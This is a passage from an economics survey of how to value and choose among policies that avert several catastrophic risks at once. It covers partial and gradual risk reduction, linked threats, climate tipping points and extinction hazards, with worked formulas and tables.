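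Recovery matters more. As noted earlier, countries appear to regain about half of the output they lose in a disaster. If this halved the average lasting loss from all seven threats, and we ignore the temporary damage, the total benefit of averting them would fall from 4.4 to 0.34 with η at 4. At the listed costs, the one-at-a-time test would then correctly accept only the virus. With η at 2, the test would accept four threats and be wrong only about storms, which would barely pass. The large interdependence at high values of η therefore depends heavily on the assumption that economies never recover.

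That assumption is more plausible for some harms than for others. Deaths from a pandemic are permanent, even if the economy recovers. But converting those deaths into lost consumption, as the 2015 paper does, probably overstates how much pandemics raise the value of averting other threats.

### Disagreement about the odds

Both the test and the hurdle need an agreed probability for each threat. With η at 2 and the other six threats unchanged, people who accept Graham Allison's estimate for nuclear terrorism would give up 15% of consumption to avert it, while people who accept his critics' estimate would give up 1%, less than the 3% that averting it costs. Averaging the two estimates gives a single answer, but half the population may still vote against it.

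Baker and colleagues study how such disagreement affects w when there is only one type of disaster. Their model has two equally large voting blocs, optimists and pessimists, and the pessimists believe disasters are three times as frequent as the optimists do. Pessimists buy insurance against disasters from optimists in financial markets. A policy goes ahead only if neither group expects to lose by it, after any compensation from the other.

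| | Making disasters harmless | Eliminating disasters |
|---|---|---|
| w if everyone agrees | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| w with disagreement and compensation | 46.1% | 38.1% |
| w with disagreement and no compensation | 43.3% | 33.8% |

A sea wall is an example of a policy that makes disasters harmless. People can still bet on whether the sea will rise, and disagreement lowers w by about 17%, mainly because private insurance already provides part of the protection. Stopping the sea from rising would also end the betting, which both groups expect to profit from, so disagreement lowers w by 32%, or by about 40% if the groups can't compensate each other.

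In this model w also changes with recent events. A disaster moves wealth from the optimists to the pessimists, because the optimists have to pay out. Willingness to pay for prevention then rises, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk. A government could therefore reject a project one year and accept it the next with no change in the threat or the cost.

These percentages should not be applied directly to global catastrophes. Disasters in the model happen about seven times every ten years, so they resemble economic shocks more than a mega-virus. The model also assumes that markets work perfectly and that insurers always pay, which is doubtful after a nuclear war, and no payment can compensate the dead. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because Baker and colleagues find that disagreement may raise w when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below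 1, as it is in Martin and Pindyck's model whenever η is above 1.

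## Reducing risks partly or gradually

Most policies lower a risk without removing it, and society can often choose how far to lower it. Inspecting shipping containers would stop only some nuclear attacks, and no vaccine programme would stop every pandemic. Martin and Pindyck extend their rule to such policies by giving each threat a share p, the fraction of its risk that society removes. The benefits of reducing different threats still add, and the costs still multiply.

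### The value of removing part of a risk

Suppose that pandemics arrive at random at a rate λ, and that a policy would stop each one with probability p. The pandemics that it would stop then form a random process of their own, with an arrival rate of pλ. Those that would get through form another, independent process with a rate of (1−p)λ. An analyst can therefore list them as two separate threats, one that the policy averts completely and one that it doesn't affect. The utility-loss rate of the averted part is pL, and dividing by A gives its benefit:

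B(p) = pB.

Removing 30% of a risk brings 30% of the benefit in utility terms. Willingness to pay is not proportional in this way. Putting pB into the formula for w gives

w(p) = 1 − (1 + pB)^(−1/(η−1)),

which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Halving a risk is therefore worth more than half as much as eliminating it. With η at 4 and the other six threats present, society would give up 30.9% of its consumption to eliminate the mega-virus and 20.8% to halve the risk.

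The two halves behave like separate threats, so each is background risk for the other. Once the first half is gone, removing the second is worth only 12.7% of remaining consumption.

The same method handles a choice of partial measures. Martin and Pindyck describe a threat with arrival rate λ that society can reduce by 20% at one cost or by 30% at a higher cost, but can't eliminate. They split it into three threats with arrival rates of 0.2λ, 0.3λ and 0.5λ, and society can avert only the first two. The split works only if the two measures stop different events. Two border checks that independently catch 20% and 30% of attackers would together catch 44%, not 50%. If the 30% measure is a larger version of the 20% one, society can choose only one of them.

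The formula B(p) = pB also assumes that a policy stops the same share of mild and severe events. Inspections that catch only crude plots, for example, reduce L by a smaller share than they reduce the number of attacks. Other policies make events less harmful instead of less frequent. Economists use the term "self-protection" for reducing the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for reducing its size. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026) models a choice between the two in which spending more on one may raise the marginal cost of the other.

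The method can handle both kinds of policy if p is defined as the share of L that a policy removes. With η at 4, halving the arrival rate of the mega-virus removes half of its L. Halving its average loss, from a sixth of consumption to a twelfth, removes three quarters, because the worst pandemics account for so much of L. Society would give up 26.5% of its consumption to halve the average loss, compared with 20.8% to halve the arrival rate.

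### Choosing how much of each risk to remove

When society can choose every p freely, the logarithm of the score becomes

log V = log(1 + Σp_iB_i) − Σk_i(p_i), with k_i(p) = log(1 + K_i(p)),

where K_i(p) is the cost in utility terms of removing a share p of threat i. The best plan depends on how quickly k_i rises with p.

As a benchmark, Martin and Pindyck assume that removing a share p of a risk and then a share q costs the same as removing p + q in one step. They give the example of a deadly virus that might come from goats or from chimpanzees, where society can pay for research on either animal or on both. Under this assumption

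1 − τ_i(p) = (1 − τ_i)^p, so k_i(p) = p × k_i, with k_i = log(1 + K_i).

If eliminating a threat costs 20% of consumption, halving it costs 10.6%, and removing the other half takes 10.6% of what is left.

Removing slightly more of threat i raises the first term of log V at a rate of B_i/(1 + Σp_jB_j) and costs k_i. Society should therefore do more as long as

B_i / k_i > 1 + Σp_jB_j.

The right-hand side is the hurdle, which now counts only the part of each benefit that society obtains. The hurdle is the same for every threat, while each threat has its own fixed ratio of B to k. Society should avert a threat completely if its ratio is above the hurdle and leave it alone if its ratio is below. It should partly avert a threat only if the ratio equals the hurdle, which can be true of at most one threat unless some threats have the same ratio.

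If society partly averts two threats with different benefit-cost ratios, it could get the same total benefit at lower cost by doing a little more about the threat with the higher ratio and a little less about the other. It should continue this shift until it has either averted the first threat completely or stopped its efforts against the second.

For the same reason, working down a ranked list is safe here, though it can fail when society must avert each threat completely or not at all. Society ranks the threats by B/k and averts each one completely, until averting the next one completely would raise the hurdle above its ratio. It averts that threat only until the hurdle equals the ratio.

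Martin and Pindyck's example of a failed ranking shows the difference. One threat is cheap to avert, with a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, and the other is costly, with a B of 36 and a K of 4. The ratio of B to k is 23.8 for the cheap threat and 22.4 for the costly one. Averting the cheap threat completely raises the hurdle from 1 to 9, still well below 22.4, so society should start on the costly one. Averting a share p of the costly threat raises the hurdle by another 36p, so it reaches 22.4 when p is 37%. The table uses an η of 4 to convert the results into shares of consumption.

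| Society averts | Score V | Equivalent rise in consumption | Share of consumption taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap threat only | 6.43 | 86% | 11% |
| Costly threat only | 7.40 | 95% | 42% |
| Both completely | 6.43 | 86% | 48% |
| Cheap threat and 37% of the costly one | 8.79 | 106% | 27% |

If each threat must be averted completely or not at all, the best choice is still to avert only the costly one. But averting the cheap one completely and 37% of the costly one leaves society better off and requires much less tax.

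Allowing partial effort makes far less difference for the list of seven threats, where each project is smaller. With η at 2, the best set does not change. With η at 4, society should avert 19% of the storm risk in addition to the four threats it already averts completely, for a gain equivalent to about 0.002% of consumption. The 27% given earlier for storms assumes that the tax rises in proportion to p.

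### When the last units of safety cost more

Under the benchmark, removing the last tenth of a risk costs the same as removing the first. Martin and Pindyck note that this would not hold if a risk could be halved at a finite cost but not eliminated at any price. Port inspectors, for example, can start with the busiest routes, but stopping the last few smugglers would mean searching every boat on every beach.

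Martin and Pindyck therefore also consider costs that rise from almost nothing for the first unit of safety to infinity for the last. Society should then reduce every threat and eliminate none. It should choose the shares so that

B_i / k_i′(p_i) = 1 + Σp_jB_j

for every threat, where k_i′ is the marginal cost of removing slightly more of the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would expand each programme until its marginal cost in utility terms, K_i′(p_i), had risen to B_i. Society should stop earlier, while B_i is still the larger of the two.

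Suppose η is 2 and society faces two identical threats, each with a B of 1 and a cost of k(p) = 0.2 × (−log(1−p) − p). Halving one threat costs 3.8% of consumption, removing 90% costs 24%, and removing 99% costs 51%. An agency that expected the other threat to remain would remove 74% of its own, at a cost of 11.5% of consumption. But society does best if each agency removes 68%, at a cost of 8.8%. If both remove 74% instead, society loses the equivalent of about 1% of consumption. So assessing the threats one at a time makes both programmes somewhat too large here, but it doesn't lead society to fund a programme it should have rejected.

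It is hard to tell from budgets which kind of cost is more common. *Strategic Risk Reduction* assumes that marginal costs rise for both frequency and severity. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) models homeland security planning for natural hazards, disease and other threats in Iowa, and finds that each increase in the budget reduces expected losses by less than the one before. Rising costs for each threat would produce this pattern, but so would funding the best projects first, even if every project had constant costs.

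Some programmes instead have high costs at the start. A vaccine factory that can supply half the population may cost nearly as much to build as one that can supply everybody. In such cases, society should usually carry out the full programme or none of it, so the all-or-nothing rule is the better guide.

### Reducing a risk over time

Many risks change slowly because they depend on something that accumulates, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere or medical knowledge about a disease. Society reduces them through years of effort, and each year's effort may be small. Assessing projects one at a time works well when they are small. Tsur and Zemel (2017), in *Coping with Multiple Catastrophic Threats*, studied whether it also works for threats reduced gradually, using a model in which society can adjust its efforts continuously. In the draft of the article (Tsur and Zemel, 2016), they conclude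 that society still has to consider all the threats together, because the total effort is large even when each step is small.

In the model, society has a constant income of 1. It spends a share q on reducing each threat and consumes what is left, c = 1 − Σq. Relative risk aversion is 2. Each threat depends on a stock of pollution P, which changes at a rate of

dP/dt = e − q − rP,

where e is the yearly emissions without any effort and r is the rate at which the stock decays naturally. The arrival rate of the catastrophe is αP, so a larger stock makes it more likely. Each event permanently multiplies utility, a negative number, by a factor φ greater than 1. The utility-loss rate is therefore

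L = αP(φ−1) = DP, with D = α(φ−1).

Tsur and Zemel call D the damage parameter. It combines the effect of pollution on the risk with the harm from each event.

The model has no growth, so A is δ − ΣD_iP_i. If society holds every stock constant, welfare is −1/(cA), which has the same form as in the 2015 model when η is 2. Society then has to decide how low to hold each stock. Removing one more unit costs one unit of consumption now. It also costs r units every year afterwards, because a smaller stock decays by less and society has to make up the difference. In return, the utility-loss rate falls permanently by D. For a stock that society should control only partly, Tsur and Zemel's condition can be written as

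cD = A(A + r).

If the left-hand side is larger, society should reduce the stock further.

In the numerical examples, δ is 3%, r is 1% and each threat has emissions of 0.5. An effort of 0.5 therefore eliminates a threat in the long run, while with no effort its stock rises to 50. D is 0.001 for the low-damage threat and 0.01 for the high-damage threat.

| Threats that society faces | Effort on low-damage threat | Effort on high-damage threat | Consumption |
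|---|---|---|---|
| Low-damage only | 0.4 | – | 0.6 |
| High-damage only | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Society should eliminate the high-damage threat whether or not it also faces the low-damage one. But doing so takes half its income, so it should then spend only 0.3 on the low-damage threat instead of 0.4, and let that threat's stock settle at 20 instead of 10.

This outcome resembles Martin and Pindyck's all-or-nothing result because society eliminates one threat and partly controls the other. If both stocks decay at the same rate but have different damage parameters, the condition above can't hold for both, so society should partly control at most one. It could partly control both only if the more damaging stock also decayed faster, by a factor larger than the ratio of their damage parameters.

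### Why another threat can raise or lower effort

Tsur and Zemel also compare a society that faces one threat with a society that faces two identical ones. The table gives the long-run effort on each threat, using their formulas. (With identical threats, the model determines only the total effort, so the figures for two threats are averages.)

| Damage parameter D | Effort on a lone threat | Effort on each of two threats |
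|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The second threat raises the effort on each when D is below 0.001 and lowers it when D is above 0.001. At exactly 0.001 it makes no difference.

A second threat has two opposing effects. It exposes society to more risk, which lowers A and makes reducing either threat more valuable. Tsur and Zemel call this the hazard effect. Society must also pay for both efforts from the same income, which lowers c and makes each further unit of effort a greater sacrifice. They call this the consumption effect. The hazard effect is stronger when D is low, because society spends little on each threat and still has plenty to consume, but the consumption effect is stronger when D is high, because the efforts take most of society's income.

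In Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model with η above 1, the no-background test never leads to too much prevention. But in Tsur and Zemel's example, it leads to an effort of 0.4 on the low-damage threat, when the right effort is 0.3.

The difference comes from the way the costs combine, not from the gradual effort. Tsur and Zemel subtract every effort from the same fixed income, whereas Martin and Pindyck's taxes compound. If Tsur and Zemel's costs also compounded, consumption would be the product of the terms (1−q_i), and the condition for threat i would become

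(1 − q_i)D_i = A(A + r_i).

Spending on other threats no longer appears in it, so only the hazard effect remains. The low-damage threat would then receive 0.4 whether or not society also had to eliminate the high-damage one. With two identical threats and a D of 0.001, society would spend about 0.45 on each, compared with 0.40 if it faced only one.

The consumption effect is worth taking seriously because the costs of real programmes often do add, but the examples exaggerate its size. With two high-damage threats, society spends 98% of its income on prevention and lives on the remaining 2%, because a total stock above 3 would make A zero or negative and welfare infinitely bad. Each programme on the list of seven threats costs 1 to 4% of consumption, so adding one reduces what society can spend on the others by far less than in the examples.

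The model also doesn't show how quickly to respond, since Tsur and Zemel work out only the long-run level of each stock. And it assumes that a catastrophe changes neither the stock of pollution nor the income available for reducing it. *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2021), a later survey of models of environmental catastrophes, reports that the best response depends strongly on what triggers an event, what kind of damage it does and how the system behaves afterwards. For instance, a pandemic that left behind immunity and better vaccines would reduce the need for further effort, while a war that destroyed laboratories would make further effort harder.

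## Catastrophes that share causes or remedies

Martin and Pindyck assume that different types of catastrophe strike independently, so in the model so far, averting one changes the value of averting another but not the other's probability. Many real threats are linked more directly. The intelligence work that might stop a nuclear attack might also stop a biological one, a melting ice sheet can disrupt an ocean current, and a laboratory that develops vaccines can leak a virus. Such links can change the best set to avert even when η is 1 and the one-at-a-time test would otherwise be exact.

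### One policy against two risks

Suppose a single policy would avert both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. Martin and Pindyck merge the two into one type of catastrophe. If nuclear attacks occur at a rate of λ₁ and biological attacks at a rate of λ₂, the combined rate is λ₁ + λ₂, and a share λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) of the attacks are nuclear. In the list of seven threats, both rates are 0.04 per year, so an attack of either kind occurs every 12.5 years on average, and half of the attacks are nuclear.

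The utility-loss rate of the merged type is the sum of the original two, so the benefits add as before, but society pays one tax instead of two. With η at 2, the merged type has a B of 0.143. If a single 3% tax paid for averting both kinds of attack, the ratio of benefit to cost would be 4.6, compared with 3.1 for nuclear terrorism and 1.6 for bioterrorism when each has its own 3% tax. With η at 4, the joint policy would be in the best set, although averting bioterrorism alone is not.

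The costs of averting some catastrophes probably overlap. Martin and Pindyck include extra surveillance and intelligence in the cost of averting each of the two kinds of terrorism, so listing the two separately may count the same spending twice.

A policy can also lower several risks by different amounts. As with any partial measure, the analyst splits each threat into the part the policy removes and the part it leaves, then merges the removed parts. A policy that removes a share p₁ of one threat and a share p₂ of another has a benefit of p₁B₁ + p₂B₂.

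### When a side benefit counts

With η at 2, the climate policy is not among the five policies society should adopt, because its ratio of 1.21 is below its hurdle of 1.45. But suppose it would also prevent all storm losses, which society currently averts with a separate policy costing 2%.

| Society's choice | Total benefit | Share of consumption taxed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best five, including the storm policy | 0.451 | 11.4% | 1.285 |
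| Best five and the climate policy | 0.501 | 15.0% | 1.276 |
| Climate policy replaces the storm policy | 0.501 | 13.3% | 1.302 |

Society should now adopt the climate policy and cancel the storm policy, for a gain equivalent to 1.4% of consumption. The switch costs only about 2% of remaining consumption, and its extra benefit is 2.4 times its extra cost. But if society keeps the storm policy, the climate policy is still not worth adopting, because no storm losses remain for it to prevent.

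A side benefit therefore counts only against risks that would otherwise remain. Reducing storm damage counts in the climate policy's favor because society can stop paying for the storm policy. If society had already moved the coastal homes and buried the power lines, and couldn't recover the money, that benefit would no longer count. A much smaller side benefit against a risk that nobody was averting would count in full. With the storm policy still in place, the climate policy would need an extra benefit of only 0.010, about a fifth of the benefit of averting storms.

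The example overstates the climate policy's benefits, because cutting emissions can't prevent storms that would have happened anyway. If the climate policy replaced the storm policy, it would have to prevent at least 62% of storm losses to be worth adopting. The figure falls to 33% if society can scale down the storm policy and save a proportionate part of its cost.

### One catastrophe that sets off another

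*Complex systems*, a page by ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters, describes a chain of catastrophes. Drought and heat drive people from their homes, crowded refugees become more vulnerable to a pandemic, and the combined crisis leads to border conflicts, perhaps between nuclear powers. ALLFED gives no probabilities for these steps. Long chains quickly become unlikely, so a single likely link between two catastrophes matters more. If each of three steps had a one in ten chance of following from the last, the first disaster would set off the whole chain only once in a thousand times.

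Suppose that catastrophe X sets off catastrophe Y with probability q. On average, X multiplies utility by a and Y multiplies it by b, both greater than 1 when η is above 1. The utility-loss rate that society would remove by averting X is

L_X = λ_X × [(a − 1) + q × a(b − 1)].

The second term is the harm from the Ys that X sets off. Averting Y would also remove that harm, so an analyst who adds the benefits of averting X and averting Y counts it twice. This double counting is separate from the mistake that the hurdle corrects, and it occurs even with logarithmic utility.

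Suppose that η is 2 and half of all climate catastrophes set off a mega-virus. Considered alone, averting the climate catastrophe then has a benefit of 0.078, up from 0.050, and its benefit-cost ratio rises from 1.21 to 1.86, above the hurdle, which is now 1.49. But society is already paying to avert the virus. If that programme also stops the pandemics that follow a climate catastrophe, the climate policy adds a benefit of only 0.052. Its ratio is then 1.24, below the hurdle, so society should still reject it.

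The answer changes if the pandemic programme would fail in the aftermath, for example because floods had destroyed the vaccine factories. The climate policy is then the only protection against these pandemics. Its ratio of 1.86 exceeds a hurdle of 1.46, so society should adopt it. An analyst has to know whether the later defences would still work before crediting a policy with stopping disasters at their source.

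Often one threat merely makes another more frequent. A 2025 synthesis by the economists Brock and Xepapadeas covers one such link, between land use, climate change and the emergence of infectious diseases. Even a weak link could matter if pandemic prevention is imperfect. If the pandemic programme on the list stopped only half of all pandemics for its 2% tax, preventing about 6% of the rest would make the climate policy worth adopting.

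Disasters can also make each other worse without either causing the other. ALLFED gives the example of COVID-19, which spread while parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were suffering one of their worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns restricted the movement of workers, and the pandemic and locusts together strained food supplies far more than either might have done alone. Martin and Pindyck's model leaves out this effect because it assumes that two events reduce consumption by the same percentage whether they happen in the same month or decades apart.

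A disaster may raise the cost of preventing the next one. BusinessGreen's *'Derailment risk'* (2026) reports on a paper warning of "doom loops", in which climate damage disrupts efforts to cut emissions and build resilience. Martin and Pindyck's model holds the cost of prevention, τ, constant, but in a doom loop it would rise after each event.

### Climate tipping points

Economists have studied how one catastrophe can trigger another most closely in the case of climate tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system moves into a different state, often irreversibly. Tipping points aren't independent, because warming makes all of them more likely and crossing one can change the odds of crossing another. Cutting emissions lowers all of these risks at once.

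*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014) adds three tipping points to DICE. Crossing the first raises the eventual warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide to 5°C, up from 3°C. The second halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, and the third makes economic damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square. Policymakers in the model don't know where the thresholds are, but they learn that a temperature is safe if they reach it without crossing one. Lemoine and Traeger had to solve eight nested problems, one for each combination of thresholds already crossed.

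The best carbon tax for 2015 was $5.70 per tonne of carbon dioxide without tipping points and about $11 with three tipping points. Considered separately, the tipping points raised the tax by $2.40, $1.50 and $1.10. Together they raised it by 5% more than the sum of these amounts, and by 2050 this excess had grown to 30%.

The excess is small because two effects work against each other. A tax that helps to avoid one tipping point also helps to avoid the others, which tends to make the combined increase smaller than the sum of the separate increases. But crossing one threshold can make the next more likely or more damaging, which tends to make the combined increase larger. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also finds that the tax nearly doubles and that peak warming on the best path falls by about 1°C. Tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best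 policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), modelled five specific events: the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the death of the Amazon rainforest, a more persistent El Niño, and the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards. Once warming T exceeds 1°C, each event has a yearly hazard of

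b × (1 + sum of f) × (T − 1),

where b is its basic hazard and each f is the proportional change caused by another event that has already happened. They took the values of b and f from an earlier survey of experts. The final losses run from 5 to 15% of world output, and the full effects take between 50 and 1,500 years to develop.

In Cai and colleagues' model, the social cost of carbon rises nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116 per tonne, but little of the increase comes from tipping events triggering one another. With the same five events and no links between them, the cost is $109. Much of the rest depends on the recursive preferences described earlier, which raise the cost to $36 even without tipping points. Under DICE's usual preferences, the five linked events raise it only to $28.

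The averages don't show how the cost of carbon changes after a threshold is crossed. Without links between thresholds, the cost usually falls, because society can no longer prevent that loss, but with links it can jump. If Greenland tips first, the Atlantic circulation is more likely to collapse, and society should cut emissions faster to save it. Once the circulation has also collapsed, the cost of carbon drops sharply. In Martin and Pindyck's model, by contrast, a catastrophe does not change w.

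Cai and colleagues also cite Martin and Pindyck to argue that other threats, such as pandemics, should make society more willing to pay to avoid tipping points. This argument doesn't fit well with the preferences they assume in their model. They set the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at 1.5, which makes θ about 0.67. In the recursive version of Martin and Pindyck's model, background risk lowers willingness to pay whenever θ is below 1.

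A broader estimate gives a much smaller total. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) reproduced published models of eight tipping points and combined them. The tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5%, from $52 to $65. Adding up their separate effects also gives 24.5%, because interactions that raise the cost offset those that lower it. For the six tipping points that are harmful on balance, the combined increase was 28.9% and the sum of the separate increases was 27.6%. The risk is skewed towards higher costs. When they allowed for a wider range of uncertainties, tipping points at least doubled the social cost of carbon in about a tenth of the runs. They think their main estimate is probably too low, because their models omit some tipping points and interactions.

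The studies disagree most about the Atlantic circulation. Cai and colleagues assume that its collapse would cost 15% of world output, more than any other event in their model. Dietz and colleagues find that a slowdown would lower the cost of carbon by 1.4%, because it would spare some countries harmful warming. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake*, point out that a weaker circulation also leaves more carbon dioxide in the air, which could by itself turn the slowdown into a net cost. In a conference abstract, Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026) report that the temperature changes still lower the cost of carbon, but only because the world is cooler on average. The regional pattern of the changes raises the cost. A slowdown is milder than a collapse, so these results don't directly contradict Cai and colleagues. But the jump in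 Cai and colleagues' cost of carbon after Greenland melts depends on the collapse being very harmful.

The physical links may still be strong. Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2025), in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, modelled nine linked parts of the climate system and found that the links tend to destabilise it, most noticeably after 2100. Discounting removes almost all of such distant harm from a carbon price. At 3% a year, a loss in 2150 counts for about a fortieth of the same loss today. The finding that tipping elements add only a few per cent to the cost of carbon by triggering one another is therefore weak evidence about faster chains, such as one from a war to a famine.

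### Policies that lower one risk and raise another

A remedy can itself be dangerous. If a policy removes a utility-loss rate of L but creates a new risk with a rate of L′, its benefit is (L − L′)/A. The further the policy was above its hurdle before counting the new risk, the larger L′ can be before society should reject the policy.

With η at 2, the pandemic programme on the list would still be worth its cost if it caused 86 pandemics for every 100 it prevented. The bioterrorism programme can cause very little harm before it stops being worthwhile, because its ratio of 1.58 is only slightly above its hurdle of 1.40. It includes developing vaccines and antiviral drugs, and this research could accidentally release a dangerous organism. One extra mega-virus every 1,700 years would make the programme not worth funding.

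As with side benefits, only the remaining risk counts. If the pandemic programme would also stop a virus that escaped from a laboratory, leaks do no harm in the model, and society should keep both programmes. Assuming that the programme would stop an engineered virus is a strong assumption, because such a virus might spread faster than the natural ones it was designed to stop.

### Projects that make good events likelier

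Martin and Pindyck extend their rule to projects that raise the chance of something good, such as blue-sky research that might lead to a breakthrough. They call the good events bonanzas. A bonanza permanently multiplies consumption by some z greater than 1, and a project that produces bonanzas at a rate of λ raises A by

G = λ × (1 − E[z^(1−η)]).

The benefit B is G/A, and benefits still add while costs multiply. A research programme can therefore compete with preventing catastrophes. Suppose η is 2 and a programme costing 2% of consumption leads to a breakthrough every 25 years on average, each raising consumption by a fifth. Its B is 0.252, higher than for averting the mega-virus. Adding it to the best five projects raises the hurdle for bioterrorism from 1.40 to 1.65, so society should stop averting bioterrorism.

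But gains and losses are not symmetrical. When η is above 1, utility can approach zero but never exceed it, so G can't be larger than λ, however large the breakthroughs. Losses have no such limit. With η at 4, a 10% gain in consumption moves utility 25% closer to zero, while a 10% loss moves it 37% further away.

Some technologies can cause both catastrophes and bonanzas. Martin and Pindyck mention unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology among the catastrophes they leave out, but nanotechnology could also come from the research they count as a source of bonanzas. If such a technology pays for itself, society should adopt it when G exceeds the utility-loss rate of the accidents it causes. The other threats don't affect this condition, because they change only A.

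Take the same breakthroughs, one every 25 years, and suppose that each accident does as much damage as a mega-virus. With logarithmic utility, the technology is worth having if accidents happen less than once every 27 years. The figure is 38 years when η is 2 and 89 years when it is 4. People who agree about all the facts could therefore still disagree about whether to allow the technology. (An accident that ended humanity would need a different calculation, since no later breakthrough could make up for it.)

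Safeguards can make a harmful technology worth adopting. Suppose η is 2 and accidents happen every 25 years, so that the technology alone does more harm than good. Suppose also that safeguards costing 1% of consumption would halve the number of accidents. Society would reject both if it evaluated them separately, because the safeguards are useless without the technology. Together they have a benefit of 0.063 and a ratio of 6.2, well above the hurdle of 1.45 set by the best five projects. The two are complements, whereas most preventions in the model are substitutes when η is above 1.

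### Measures against many hazards at once

In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Sepasspour (2023) argues that threats as different as nuclear weapons, pandemics and space weather share drivers, including geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. One policy that reduced a shared driver would lower many risks, and reducing geopolitical competition might have few drawbacks.

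Growth and technology are harder to treat this way, because they also make future generations richer. With η at 2, slowing growth by a tenth of a percentage point lowers A by 0.001. To offset this, the slowdown would have to remove about 7% of the total yearly burden of the seven threats. If society had already averted the best five to avert, the slowdown would have to remove 61% of the remaining burden.

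Other all-hazards measures, such as food resilience, limit the damage after a disaster, whatever caused it. Stored food and plans for producing more when ordinary farming fails could help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a pandemic that kept farm workers at home. Such a measure may do only a little against each threat, but the benefits add up. When η is 2, society would give up 4.9% of its consumption for a measure that removed a tenth of the losses from all seven threats on the list, slightly more than it would give up to avert the climate threat entirely.

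That figure assumes that society has averted nothing else. Once society has averted the five threats that are best to avert, the same measure can reduce only the losses from climate change and earthquakes, and it is worth 0.4% of consumption. Programmes aimed at specific threats rarely avert them completely, which strengthens the case for general measures. If society could remove only half of each of those five threats, a measure that removed a tenth of the remaining losses would be worth 2.3%.

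General measures are most valuable against threats that nobody has listed, which no specific programme can target. If unlisted threats imposed the same total burden as the seven listed ones, the extra background risk would justify averting all seven. Even after averting them, society would give up 4.9% of its consumption for a measure that removed a tenth of the losses from the unlisted threats.

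These calculations assume that a measure works equally well against every threat, which is unlikely. Stored grain can prevent a famine during a pandemic but doesn't cure the disease. A catastrophe might also disable the measure itself. ALLFED notes that a megatsunami could destroy many ports, and a food plan that relied on shipping would then fail. An analyst should therefore estimate the share of losses that a measure would prevent for each threat separately, after allowing for existing programmes.

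## When a catastrophe would end humanity

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse. It would end every project and culture and prevent all the lives that might have followed.

The method used so far to convert deaths into lost consumption can't capture this difference. With s at 7 and η at 2, it equates the deaths of 99% of people with an 87.4% fall in everyone's consumption, and the deaths of everyone with an 87.5% fall. In the model, growth then resumes and further catastrophes may follow, which makes no sense after extinction.

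A model of extinction must allow one event to end the whole future. In such a model, preventing one extinction risk makes preventing another more valuable, so the two efforts are complements. Efforts to prevent consumption catastrophes, by contrast, are substitutes when η is above 1.

### Two extinction risks

An extinction hazard (h) is the yearly probability rate of an event that ends humanity. If the hazard is constant, the chance that humanity still exists after t years is e^(−ht), so the hazard reduces the expected value of later years just as a discount rate does. If every year of human existence has a value of v, and H is the total of all the extinction hazards, the whole future is worth

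v / (δ + H).

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, each year has a value of 1 and society discounts later years at 1%. Two independent extinction hazards, each of 1% a year, stay constant unless society removes them. Society can remove either hazard completely and immediately, but doing so reduces each year's value by 40% for as long as humanity survives. The reductions compound, so removing the second hazard takes 40% of what remains after removing the first. There is no growth and no other threat.

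| Hazards removed | Value of the future before costs | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One | 50 | 30 |
| Both | 100 | 36 |

Each prevention fails the one-at-a-time test, because paying for it alone lowers the value of the future from 33.3 to 30. But paying for both raises it to 36. Before costs, removing either hazard adds 16.7, and then removing the other adds 50. With both hazards in place, humanity survives for only 50 years on average, so removing just one protects little. Doing so doubles the average to 100 years, however, so removing the other then protects much more.

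Society would give up 33% of each year's value to remove one extinction hazard while the other remained, and 50% if the other were already gone. In the earlier example of two consumption catastrophes, averting one lowered w for the other from 40% to 33%. Averting a consumption catastrophe makes future people richer, so the next loss hurts them less. Averting extinction makes it more likely that there will be any future people, so removing the other hazard is worth more.

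Separate agencies also err in the opposite direction here, by doing too little. If each agency assumes that the other hazard will remain, neither will act when removing its own hazard costs more than a third of each year's value. Society should remove both hazards as long as each costs no more than 42% to remove, and there is no cost at which it should remove only one.

### A hurdle that falls

The general rule resembles Martin and Pindyck's. Willingness to pay to remove hazard i is

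w_i = h_i / (δ + H),

and because the denominator is the same for every hazard, the values of w now add exactly. Removing a set S and paying for it multiplies the value of the future by

(product of (1−τ_i) over S) / (1 − sum of w_i over S).

Adding hazard j to the set is worthwhile if

w_j / τ_j > 1 − sum of w_i over S.

The hurdle on the right starts at 1 and falls with each hazard society removes. In the illustration, each prevention has a ratio of 0.83, which is below the first hurdle of 1 but above the second of 0.67. The rule is the same as Martin and Pindyck's with η set to zero, where B equals −w and K equals −τ.

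How costs combine matters a great deal here. If the two taxes of 40% added up to 80%, removing both hazards would leave a future worth only 20. When taxes add, a set of preventions passes only if its total w exceeds its total τ, so two preventions that each fail alone also fail as a pair.

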